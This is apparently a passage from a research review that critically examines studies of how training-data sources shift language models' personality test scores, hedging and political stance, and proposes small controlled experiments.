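Later studies changed the data and gave the resulting models a multiple-choice inventory. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* reports that "dark" personality traits emerged after continued pretraining on one kind of junk post from Twitter/X. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which is mainly about the effect of text about AI, also gave its base models a personality test. *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026) comes closest to comparing sources. It continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on each of 11 different selections from the Pile, with about 68.6 million tokens per selection, and gave each variant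 a name that suited its data. It then gave each variant 1,000 items from the Machine Personality Inventory and averaged the answers for each trait on a scale from 1 to 5.

Two of the variants, Health Advisor and Cultural Scholar, include Wikipedia in their training data. The table compares them with the original model, the variants with the most similar sources, and the mathematical variant.

| Variant | Sources | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
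|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No further training | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Health Advisor | Wikipedia, biomedical papers | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Biomedical Expert | Biomedical papers, grant abstracts | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Cultural Scholar | Wikipedia, classic books | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Literary Classicist | Classic books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
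| Scientific Mathematician | Scientific preprints, mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |

Wikipedia has no consistent effect in these figures. Conscientiousness is 0.40 higher in Health Advisor than in Biomedical Expert, but 0.26 lower in Cultural Scholar than in Literary Classicist.

All the averages, including those of the variants left out of the table, are between 2.75 and 3.46, near the midpoint of 3. The standard deviations range from 1.07 to 1.58. Picking answers at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model is close to this, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44.

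How large a difference has to be to mean anything depends on the number of items. If the 1,000 items split evenly over the five traits, each average rests on n = 200 answers, and the standard error of a difference between two models is

SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. Literary Classicist's neuroticism fell from 3.14 to 2.75. With standard deviations of 1.41 and 1.15, the standard error is 0.13, so the drop of 0.39 is about three standard errors. The mathematician's agreeableness rose from 3.07 to 3.14, which is only half a standard error. Wang and colleagues nevertheless build an account on it, in which the "we" of mathematical prose ("We denote...") produces a "Polite Lecturer".

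Comparing eleven variants with the original model on five traits gives 55 comparisons. A difference of three standard errors would be rare in a single comparison, but noise alone has about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one in 55 independent comparisons. The drop in neuroticism is therefore only suggestive.

However, by the same calculation, 17 of the 55 differences exceed two standard errors, while chance would produce two or three. The largest are in extraversion, which fell in all 11 variants, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16. Because it fell after training on novels, court opinions and computer code alike, the fall is not evidence that the source matters. The original model's score may have been high by chance, or further training of any kind may move the answers toward the middle.

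Comparing the variants with one another removes this problem. Across the 11 variants, the average scores for extraversion and agreeableness have standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.09, and sampling noise alone would give about 0.09. For openness and conscientiousness the standard deviation is 0.15, which is more than noise would usually produce, so the choice of text probably did change the answers for those two traits.

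It may not have changed anything like a personality, though. The legal variant's standard deviations are between 1.07 and 1.13 on every trait, while Biomedical Expert's are between 1.46 and 1.58. Such a uniform difference suggests that the legal variant chose the ends of the scale less often, whatever the question. A new preference for certain answer letters would have the same effect and could also move the averages.

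Wang and colleagues also claim that features of the text cause a model's traits. They measured five features in a sample of each corpus, including the share of sentences that are commands, and expected commands to make a model more extraverted. The mathematical corpus has by far the most commands, at 12 percent of sentences, yet its variant scored 2.99 for extraversion, below the original model. Across all 11 variants, the correlation between commands and extraversion is about −0.3, the opposite of what they predicted, though with so few variants the true correlation could easily be zero.

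The paper explains exceptions by bringing in another feature. Technical Communicator, which was trained on programming forums and code, uses "I" and "you" often but scores low on agreeableness (2.88), and the paper attributes this to the changeable mood of the forums. Business Advisor has nearly the same values on the relevant features but scores higher, at 3.08. With five features, five traits and 11 variants, it is possible to find an explanation like this for almost any result.

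The experiment changed the data while holding the starting model and the number of tokens fixed, so in principle it could have supported a causal claim about the sources as a whole. But it used a single base model and apparently one training run per variant. The standard errors above reflect only variation from the choice of questions, and a second run on the same text might change the scores by a similar amount. To show that commands in particular matter, Wang and colleagues would have had to vary only the commands.

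### Models trained on a single register

A better set of models for this purpose already exists, but its makers tested only the models' abilities. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of 12 classes. These include discussion forums, how-to guides, news, song lyrics, descriptions of people and things, and an "Opinion" class of reviews, opinion blogs and sermons. They trained every model for up to 100 billion tokens, repeating the text of the smallest classes several times. They also trained one model on the unsorted pages for comparison.

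Myntti and colleagues scored the models on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Among the models trained on a single register, the opinion model ranked fourth and the news model was one of the worst. They also trained models on equal parts of several registers. Adding opinion pages to a mix of instructions and descriptions raised the average score enough to beat a model trained on FineWeb, while adding discussion forums and transcribed speech lowered it. A developer who followed these results would upweight opinionated text to raise benchmark scores, without knowing how that affects tone.

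Measuring tone on these models would require only the neutral prompts and sampled continuations described earlier. Comparing the Opinion model with the description model would show how far register can shift tone in the extreme case, where a model is trained on only one register. If these two models produced equally hostile or equally warm text from the same prompts, there would be little point in testing whether changing Wikipedia's share of the mixture by a few percentage points affects tone.

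The mixed models would allow a sharper test by showing whether mixing sources simply averages their tones. Suppose that, after neutral prompts, the share of hostile continuations is 1 percent for the how-to model, 1 percent for the model trained on pages that are both instructive and informational, 2 percent for the description model and 12 percent for the opinion model. If the source-mixture formula is right and the prompts fit all four registers equally well, about 4 percent of the continuations from a model trained on equal parts of each should be hostile. A rate of 8 percent would suggest that the opinion pages had also affected how the model writes instructions and descriptions, unless the opinion pages were shorter and therefore more numerous.

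Such a test would still confound register with topic, because people write reviews about films and how-to guides about plumbing. Giving every model prompts on the same subjects would reduce the problem, although a model trained only on recipes and repair manuals may produce little relevant text about rent caps in any tone.

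## Whether hedging follows the training text

People express doubt differently in forum posts and encyclopedia entries, so changing the data mixture could change a model's hedging as well as its tone. There is less evidence for this than for an effect on toxicity. No published mixture ablation seems to have measured hedging. The available evidence consists of counts of hedges in corpora, comparisons of models that differ in many ways besides their data, and studies of post-training.

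### Hedge words, internal probability and abstention

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Mauritania and it assigns "Nouakchott" a probability of 0.6. With that same internal probability, it could answer without a hedge ("It's Nouakchott"), hedge ("I think it's Nouakchott") or abstain ("I don't know"). A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that about 60 of every 100 answers with a probability of 0.6 are correct. Deleting every "I think" from its output would not change its calibration.

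These three things can vary separately in real systems too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged in 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. In that study, RLHF made models' internal probabilities less calibrated but improved the calibration of the percentages they stated in words.

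### A hedge lexicon

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four tuned models judge 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit and explain their verdicts. They scored the explanations with two short word lists:

| Type | Words |
|---|---|
| Hedges | any word beginning with "seem" or "appear"; might, could, may; perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely; unclear, uncertain |
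| Boosters | clearly, obviously; definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely |

The matching ignores capitals and counts whole words, so "maybe" does not also count as "may". A marker is dropped if "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" occurs among the three words before it. Texts of fewer than 20 words get no score. For the rest,

net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

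Here are two sentences of 25 words each, the first in the manner of a forum and the second closer to an encyclopedia:

- "I think rent caps probably reduce the supply of housing, and I may be wrong, but the council could publish its figures and settle it."
- "According to one recent study, rent caps clearly reduced the supply of rental housing, but economists have not definitely established the size of the effect."

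The first sentence has three matches ("probably", "may" and "could") and scores −12. A human reader would also find three hedges, but would count "I think", which the list omits, and not "could", which here describes what the council is able to do. In the second sentence, "clearly" counts as a booster and the negation rule drops "definitely", so the score is +4. The sentence therefore counts as confident, although it attributes its main claim to a source and ends by admitting doubt.

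The list omits first-person hedges and attributions, the forms most likely to differ between a forum and an encyclopedia. A mixture experiment would have to add both, then check the longer list by hand in each register. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but when they checked 200 occurrences by hand in their own material, they found none that expressed doubt.

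Prompt wording also affects hedging. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same dilemmas in the third person, the models' explanations contained fewer hedges and more boosters. These were tuned models, but a base model should be at least as sensitive to such a cue. Both models in a comparison therefore need prompts in the same grammatical person.

### Markers in the training text

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested how the wording of a prompt affects a model's accuracy, then looked for an explanation in a corpus. They wrote 50 openings for an answer, such as "I think it's" and "I'm certain it's", and had models complete them to answer trivia questions. Davinci, GPT-3's base model, averaged 47 percent accuracy over four question sets after hedges and 40 percent after expressions of certainty. On questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14 percent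 after "We realize it's" and 100 percent after many other openings. Openings that named a source raised accuracy on three of the four sets. On one of those three, accuracy was 66 percent after "Online says it's" and 63 percent with no added words.

They then counted a few phrases in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, which consists of questions and answers from websites where users help each other:

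| Phrases | In questions, per million words | In answers, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who need help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while helpers often hedge out of politeness, as in "I think this should work for you". If questions and answers contained equal amounts of text, the odds that a passage comes from an answer would be about 5 times higher for a passage with a hedge than for one with a certainty phrase, or (436/222) ÷ (104/280). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models imitate this usage, which would explain why a hedge leads to better answers.

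The explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not change the corpus and retrain a model. One difficulty is that their prompts already marked the question and answer with "Q:" and "A:", so a hedge should have added little evidence that an answer was under way. The counts are more useful as evidence about the corpus. Hedging varies between the questions and answers within a single source, so a quality filter that kept answers and discarded questions could change the hedge rate without changing the list of sources.

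In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", Zhou and colleagues found that 44 negated it, as in "not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. Prompts with "100%" also led to a lower probability for the right answer than prompts with "90%" in 21 of 28 comparisons.

Ulmer and colleagues compared 10,000 news articles, 500 books from Project Gutenberg, 50,000 Reddit comments and 1,000 arXiv papers. The number 100 was exceptionally common among the percentages in news, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers. The frequencies of verbal markers also differed between the four kinds of text.

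Some of those verbal differences may have nothing to do with confidence. The list of certainty markers includes "will", "proof", "evidence" and "principle", so a mathematics paper scores as more confident each time it mentions a proof. The Gutenberg books are also mostly old, so their differences from the other texts could come from their period rather than the kind of text they are.

Ulmer and colleagues also compared the ranking of markers in these corpora with the ranking in answers from six commercial models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, 67 to 77 percent of marker pairs were in the same order in both rankings. This is weak evidence that any particular source influenced the models, because "may" is more common than "ostensibly" in nearly all English text. Ulmer and colleagues also did not know whether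 these corpora were in the models' training data, and the models had gone through post-training.

### Tracing stated confidence to documents

A more direct approach is to find the training documents behind a particular statement of confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked open models questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the request for a probability. They estimated each document's influence by comparing its gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters, with the gradient for the model's stated confidence.

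The measure is the number of pairs in which the question-related document had more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence-related one did. For the tuned OLMo 2 13B it was 0.78, meaning the question-related document had more influence in about 44 percent of pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter version it was 1.42, or 59 percent. The larger model apparently relied somewhat more on text about confidence in general, whatever the question.

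The two models share most of their pretraining data, so the mixture is an unlikely cause of the difference. Xia and colleagues warn that the method's scores sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without a given document, and that looking only at the most influential document can mislead. Their results concern stated probabilities, which base models seldom produce unprompted, and provide little evidence about words like "perhaps".

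### Untuned models trained on different text

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) came closest to a mixture comparison in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China's histories, poems and Buddhist sutras. They compared it with four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models, none of them tuned. They asked each model familiar questions and questions outside its knowledge, such as "What is the internet?" for the Classical Chinese model. The table gives the rate of uncertainty markers in the sampled answers.

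| Models | Training text | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Histories, classics, sutras | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, four sizes | Web pages linked from Reddit | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| Japanese, three sizes | Wikipedia and web text | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

The Classical Chinese model hedged more on the questions it should have found easier. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the histories, where an official says "This foolish minister does not know" and then answers in detail. The model reproduces this convention when a prompt resembles such a scene. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive, because the significance test treats seven checkpoints of one training run as independent.

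The same model did distinguish true from false internally, with perplexity averaging 31.3 on prompts about real events, 74.7 on invented events and 132.8 on real events with an invented detail. But when a prompt had an explorer present the emperor with the art of flying, the model continued without hedging, "The Emperor was greatly pleased." As training went on, the perplexity gap between real and invented history widened, while the rate of hedging showed no upward trend. Perplexity was measured on the prompts, so it doesn't show how confident the model was in its own answers or whether those answers were calibrated.

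Chen and colleagues' comparison cannot support their conclusion that the conventions of the training data entirely determine how often a model hedges, because the models also differ in language and size, and their hedges were counted with different lists of markers. The Japanese models learned from general web text as well as Wikipedia, so their low rate doesn't clearly show that encyclopedic text suppresses hedging. Japanese writers often express doubt through sentence endings, which a short list of markers could easily miss. The figures also come from only ten questions per model, with about three hedged answers among 900 samples.

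### Hedging after post-training

Chen and colleagues also argue that a model has to be taught to admit ignorance, for example through RLHF, but in practice RLHF may have the opposite effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tuned models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions. With a standard prompt, only about 5 percent of answers contained any marker of certainty or uncertainty. Across prompts meant to elicit such markers or step-by-step reasoning, 20 percent of answers contained a marker of certainty and 14 percent a hedge. Of the answers with a marker of certainty, 47 percent were wrong.

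To find where this began, they gave the same prompts to earlier versions of the models. GPT-3's base model and its SFT version used more hedges than markers of certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama 2's chat version also used more markers of certainty, relative to hedges, than its base version. The three GPT-3 models may have differed in ways other than training stage, but the same shift appeared in both developers' models, which makes RLHF a likely cause.

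The tested reward model, a network that scores answers during RLHF, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a marker of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. If the scores work as in the Bradley-Terry model, a plain statement would beat a hedged one in 99.7 percent of comparisons.

The preference data behind that model show a much weaker pattern:

| Marker | In preferred texts | In rejected texts | Ratio |
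|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 0.89 |
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.92 |

Both kinds of marker were slightly rarer in the preferred texts, so the annotators did not favour confident wording as such. In direct comparisons, though, hedged texts won 8 percent less often than texts with a marker of certainty. The reward model penalises hedging far more than the annotators did. It may have exaggerated their small bias, or the test's short answers about capital cities may have been unlike most of its training data.

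Even when tuned models use such markers, their choice of marker doesn't reliably indicate accuracy. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested seven tuned models on seven sets of questions. For each marker, such as "fairly certain", they calculated how often the answers containing it were correct, then ranked the markers within each set. The average correlation between rankings on different sets was only 0.21, so a marker that ranked high on one set could rank low on another.

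Instruction data could affect hedging even before post-training. Ulmer and colleagues found more markers of certainty than hedges in three of four instruction datasets, although many of the markers were ambiguous. One of the three, OpenHermes 2.5, supplied positive examples for DCLM's quality filter, so the filter might favour pages with fewer hedges. Nobody seems to have compared the hedge rates of the pages it kept with those it discarded.

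### A prediction for encyclopedic text

Upweighting encyclopedic text should lead to fewer first-person hedges and more attributed claims, without necessarily changing calibration. This is a prediction based on the source-mixture formula and the fact that encyclopedia entries almost never contain "I think" but often contain "according to".

Suppose that, after neutral prompts, 20 percent of claims in other text have a first-person hedge and 3 percent have an attribution, while the figures for encyclopedic text are 0 and 15 percent. No claim has both. If the encyclopedic share of the mixture rises from 5 to 20 percent, the formula gives these rates:

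| Claims with | 5% encyclopedic | 20% encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|
| A first-person hedge | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| An attribution | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Either | 22.6% | 21.4% |

The two changes largely cancel, so the total barely changes and a study that pooled all the markers could miss the effect. The direction is uncertain for impersonal hedges such as "may", since both registers use them. More attributions would not mean that the claims were better sourced, because a base model can write "according to a 2014 study" when no such study exists.

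Calibration is different because the training objective bears on it directly. Suppose that a certain word comes next in a fraction q of similar contexts, and the model gives it a probability p. The expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. This holds for encyclopedia entries and forum posts alike, so changing the weights gives the model no general reason to become over- or underconfident. It could still happen indirectly. Many passes over the same articles might make a model overconfident about their contents, and a model that has read more reference text will know more facts.

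Fewer hedges could affect readers even if calibration stayed the same. In a 2024 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements from an AI system nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on statements that began with a phrase like "I'm sure".

### The smallest experiment

The easiest first check, which requires no training, is to count hedges in continuations from Penedo and colleagues' matching FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models. This would test the effect of an educational filter, though, not of the share of encyclopedic text.

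Testing the prediction itself would take four models, two for each mixture, with different random seeds. If each model trained on 20 billion tokens, a 20 percent share would be 4 billion tokens, just under the 4.3 billion in Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Neither mixture would then have to repeat an article, which removes a common confounder. The other sources would shrink in proportion. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 84 hours on one H100 GPU running at 40 percent of its peak speed. All four would take about 340 GPU hours, roughly half of what Xia and colleagues used for their study.

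Each model would then continue the same 3,000 neutral openings once, all in the same grammatical person and on the same topics. If each continuation contributes one claim, a fall in first-person hedges from 19 to 16 percent between two models would be about three standard errors. Comparing the two models trained on each mixture with different seeds would show how much of that fall could come from the training run alone.

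Scoring should separate first-person hedges, impersonal hedges, attributions and abstentions, and readers who don't know which model wrote a text should check a sample of the matches. Measuring calibration requires a separate set of questions with known answers. For these, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each answer as well as the answer's wording. The questions would have to be easy, because a model this small will know few facts. This design tests only whether the mixture affects a base model's hedging. Testing whether post-training removes the effect requires the larger factorial design.

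## Whether moral and political stance follows the training text

Researchers have studied political stance more directly than hedging. The largest study counts the opinions in several training corpora and compares them with those of the models trained on them. The correlation is high but reveals little about differences between mixtures. In a few experiments, researchers have changed the training text, either by training existing models further on politically slanted text or by replacing the whole pretraining corpus.

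### Political documents in six training sets

Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose open training data barely overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B (trained mainly on RefinedWeb) and Pythia 12B (trained on the Pile). They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 Mix and 200,000 from most of the other sets, and used all of the smaller DPO set. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text.

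Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document received the other model's label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the document received Gemma's label.

| Training set | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
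| Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile, deduplicated | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training sets contain fewer political documents than the pretraining sets, but lean further left. Some of that lean may come from safety answers, since stereotypes and respectful language are frequent topics in the post-training political documents.

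The ratios are only as reliable as the labels. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the two models together found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues point out that the table may therefore understate the lean to the left.

Neutral documents mislabeled as political could matter just as much. In the same test, 14 percent of neutral articles got a left or right label. Most web pages are much further from politics than a neutral news article, so the error rate in the corpora must be lower. But neutral documents are so common that if even 2 percent of those in the Pile were mislabeled, they would make up about 30 percent of the documents labeled political. A second test used web documents, but only ones that took a side, so it can't be used to estimate how often neutral ones are mislabeled.

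Ceron and colleagues also checked the lean without a classifier, by matching web addresses to 94 American news outlets, of which 74 (79 percent) counted as left-leaning. Those 74 outlets supplied between 80 and 86 percent of the matched documents, depending on the corpus, so most of the imbalance was already in the list of outlets.

### Stance on eight policies

A left-to-right ratio doesn't show a corpus's stance on particular policies, so Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. On 200 documents labelled by hand, its precision averaged 0.78 and its recall 0.84. The two human annotators agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Agreement was highest on environmental protection, at 0.89, and lowest on restrictive financial policy (spending cuts and debt reduction), at 0.48.

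The stance score is the one defined earlier, (S − O) / (S + O). In the Pile sample, 2,697 documents supported a liberal society, meaning civil rights and protections for minorities, and 887 opposed it. The score is (2,697 − 887) / (2,697 + 887) = +0.51. The same calculation gives these scores for all eight policies in the two corpora:

| Policy | Pile, support | Pile, oppose | Pile score | RefinedWeb score |
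|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | +0.54 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society | 2,697 | 887 | +0.51 | +0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 971 | 447 | +0.37 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
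| Restrictive financial policy | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 | −0.41 |

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of its meaning. They put every version into 12 prompt templates and sampled 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Agreeing with free childcare counts as support for an expanded welfare state. A model's stance on a policy is its average answer over the relevant statements, from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support.

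This procedure meets most of the minimum requirements for a credible measurement, but it doesn't ensure that a base model answers the question. Pythia gave many invalid answers and had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight policies. Falcon2 and the Olmo 3 base model had no significant stance on two.

### The correlation between models and corpora

Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight stances with the eight scores of its training set. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3 Mix, 0.88 between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 between Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia correlation was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93).

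The average over all seven comparisons is 0.88. Five of the seven involve Olmo 3 at some stage of training, so they are not independent evidence. The three pretraining results above average 0.82.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strong a stance is. If a corpus scores +0.5 on one policy and −0.4 on another, and a model scores +0.05 and −0.04, the model's scores are a tenth the size, but the correlation across eight such pairs would be perfect. A model that barely takes sides can therefore correlate with its corpus as strongly as one that takes sides every time.

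The larger problem is that all the corpora have nearly the same political pattern. Their scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and at 0.997 for the Pile and RefinedWeb. Based on the scores in the table, an imaginary model with no training data that took the left-wing side on all eight policies with equal strength would correlate at 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is slightly higher than Falcon2's correlation with its own corpus.

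If stance follows the mixture, each model should match its own corpus better than another model's. Ceron and colleagues show the models' scores only in a chart, so the exact cross-matches cannot be computed. But the published correlations set limits on them. If A correlates with B at r, and B with C at s, then the correlation between A and C must lie within

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

Falcon2 correlates with RefinedWeb, its own training corpus, at 0.88, and RefinedWeb correlates with the Pile at 0.997. The correlation between Falcon2 and the Pile must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, correlates with it at only 0.66, so Falcon2 matches the Pile better than Pythia does, and about as well as it matches RefinedWeb. The possible range for Olmo 3 is too wide to make the same comparison, since its base model could correlate with the Pile at anything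 from 0.76 to almost 1.

The Pile and RefinedWeb are similar enough to serve as an accidental control. Their scores differ by less than 0.06 on every policy, and no difference exceeds about 1.5 standard errors given the number of documents. If only the political content of the corpus mattered, Pythia and Falcon2 should have the same stances. But Pythia alone slightly favours restrictive migration, on which the two corpora score −0.07 and −0.09. Something else must explain this, perhaps Pythia's invalid answers or the books, arXiv papers and forum posts that Falcon2 also trained on.

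The results for Olmo 2, the previous generation, offer a similar hint. Ceron and colleagues labelled 12,790 left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning documents in Olmo 2's pretraining data, a ratio of 2.75, compared with only 1.77 for Olmo 3. They nevertheless describe the results for the two generations as very similar. This is weak evidence because the models differ in size and much else, but it suggests that a substantial change in the ratio need not have an obvious effect on stance.

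Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causation, and call for work that modifies the data. Even without new training, it would be more informative to compare differences between models with differences between their training data. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ reliably from Olmo 3's data on open foreign policy and liberal economic policy. The test would be whether Pythia and Falcon2 also differ from Olmo 3 on those two policies, and in the same direction. With two policies and three models, agreement could easily be luck, but a general lean to the left would not be enough to produce it.

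Because the corpora are so similar, swapping the whole of the Pile for RefinedWeb should change a model's stance very little if the source-mixture formula holds. An experiment that compares ordinary web corpora would probably find no effect on political stance, even if models follow their training text closely. To test whether they do, researchers have to use corpora that differ in political stance.

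### Partisan text and two encyclopedias

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of existing models on partisan news and social media. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the finding as political bias passing from the pretraining corpus into predictions on downstream tasks. Ceron and colleagues cite the same paper among studies that slightly changed a model's political leaning. It established that partisan text can shift a model, but in continued pretraining the model sees the new text last, which is a different intervention from changing that text's share of the original mixture.

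In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) matched 52,304 Wikipedia articles on politics and politicians with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. They cite an analysis by Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) that found Grokipedia's political content to be further to the right than Wikipedia's. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each set of articles for one pass, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger. They used QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

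They measured how readily a model accepts arguments from people with different politics. A simulated user debated the model for five turns on one of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. They assigned the user a political orientation and, separately, a side to defend. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. Other language models judged whether the model's last reply accepted the user's argument, and their judgements agreed closely with human labels in a check on 100 replies.

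The table gives the difference in acceptance probability between left-wing and right-wing users, in percentage points, after adjusting for the side defended and other features of the debate.

| Model | No further training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

With Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia, the advantage of left-wing users was 14.4 points smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model and 8.5 points smaller in the larger one. Elbouanani and colleagues call the smaller model's result a reversal, but the remaining advantage of −1.2 points is not distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to say the advantage disappeared.

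The topics, number of articles and training settings were the same for both encyclopedias, so this comparison is much better controlled than most. But the encyclopedias may differ in more than political content, since volunteers wrote one and a language model wrote the other. Training on Wikipedia also reduced the advantage, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger. Further training of any kind might weaken the original pattern, and a third copy of the model trained on articles about chemistry or football would have shown by how much.

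Another possible explanation for the larger model's result is that a gap in percentage points shrinks when a model accepts almost no arguments, or almost all of them. Suppose a model accepts 40 percent of left-wing users' arguments and 25 percent of right-wing users', a gap of 15 points. If both rates fell to a tenth of their original values, they would be 4 and 2.5 percent, and the gap would be 1.5 points even though the relative preference had not changed. For Qwen3-32B after Grokipedia, the confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 1.2, about half as wide as after Wikipedia. Such a narrow interval would be expected if nearly all the replies were the same.

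The starting models had almost certainly already been trained as assistants. The model is named Qwen3-8B rather than Qwen3-8B-Base, and it could already hold a five-turn debate. Elbouanani and colleagues use "base" to mean only that the model had not yet been trained on either encyclopedia. The experiment therefore shows that next-token training on political articles can change how an assistant responds to political arguments. It doesn't show what the same articles would do within a pretraining mixture, where 165 million tokens would be about 0.003 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

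A model can accept a left-wing user's reasoning without having a left-wing stance. In the main experiments, before any training on encyclopedias, the models accepted 68 percent of arguments for progressive positions by the last turn and 27 percent of arguments for conservative ones. This gap is closer to a measure of stance. The same breakdown for the models trained on encyclopedias would show whether their positions moved too, but Elbouanani and colleagues report those results only by the user's orientation. They also used one random seed throughout, so the size of the effect might vary between training runs.

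### A model trained on text from before 1931

Replacing the whole pretraining corpus would be a stronger test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers also trained a second model on modern web text. According to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*), it has the same architecture and was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb. The two base models are about as close to a controlled pair as anyone has published with such different training text.

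So far, Levine and colleagues have compared the two models only on abilities. Talkie-1930, the model trained on old text, did worse on standard benchmarks. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on average, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

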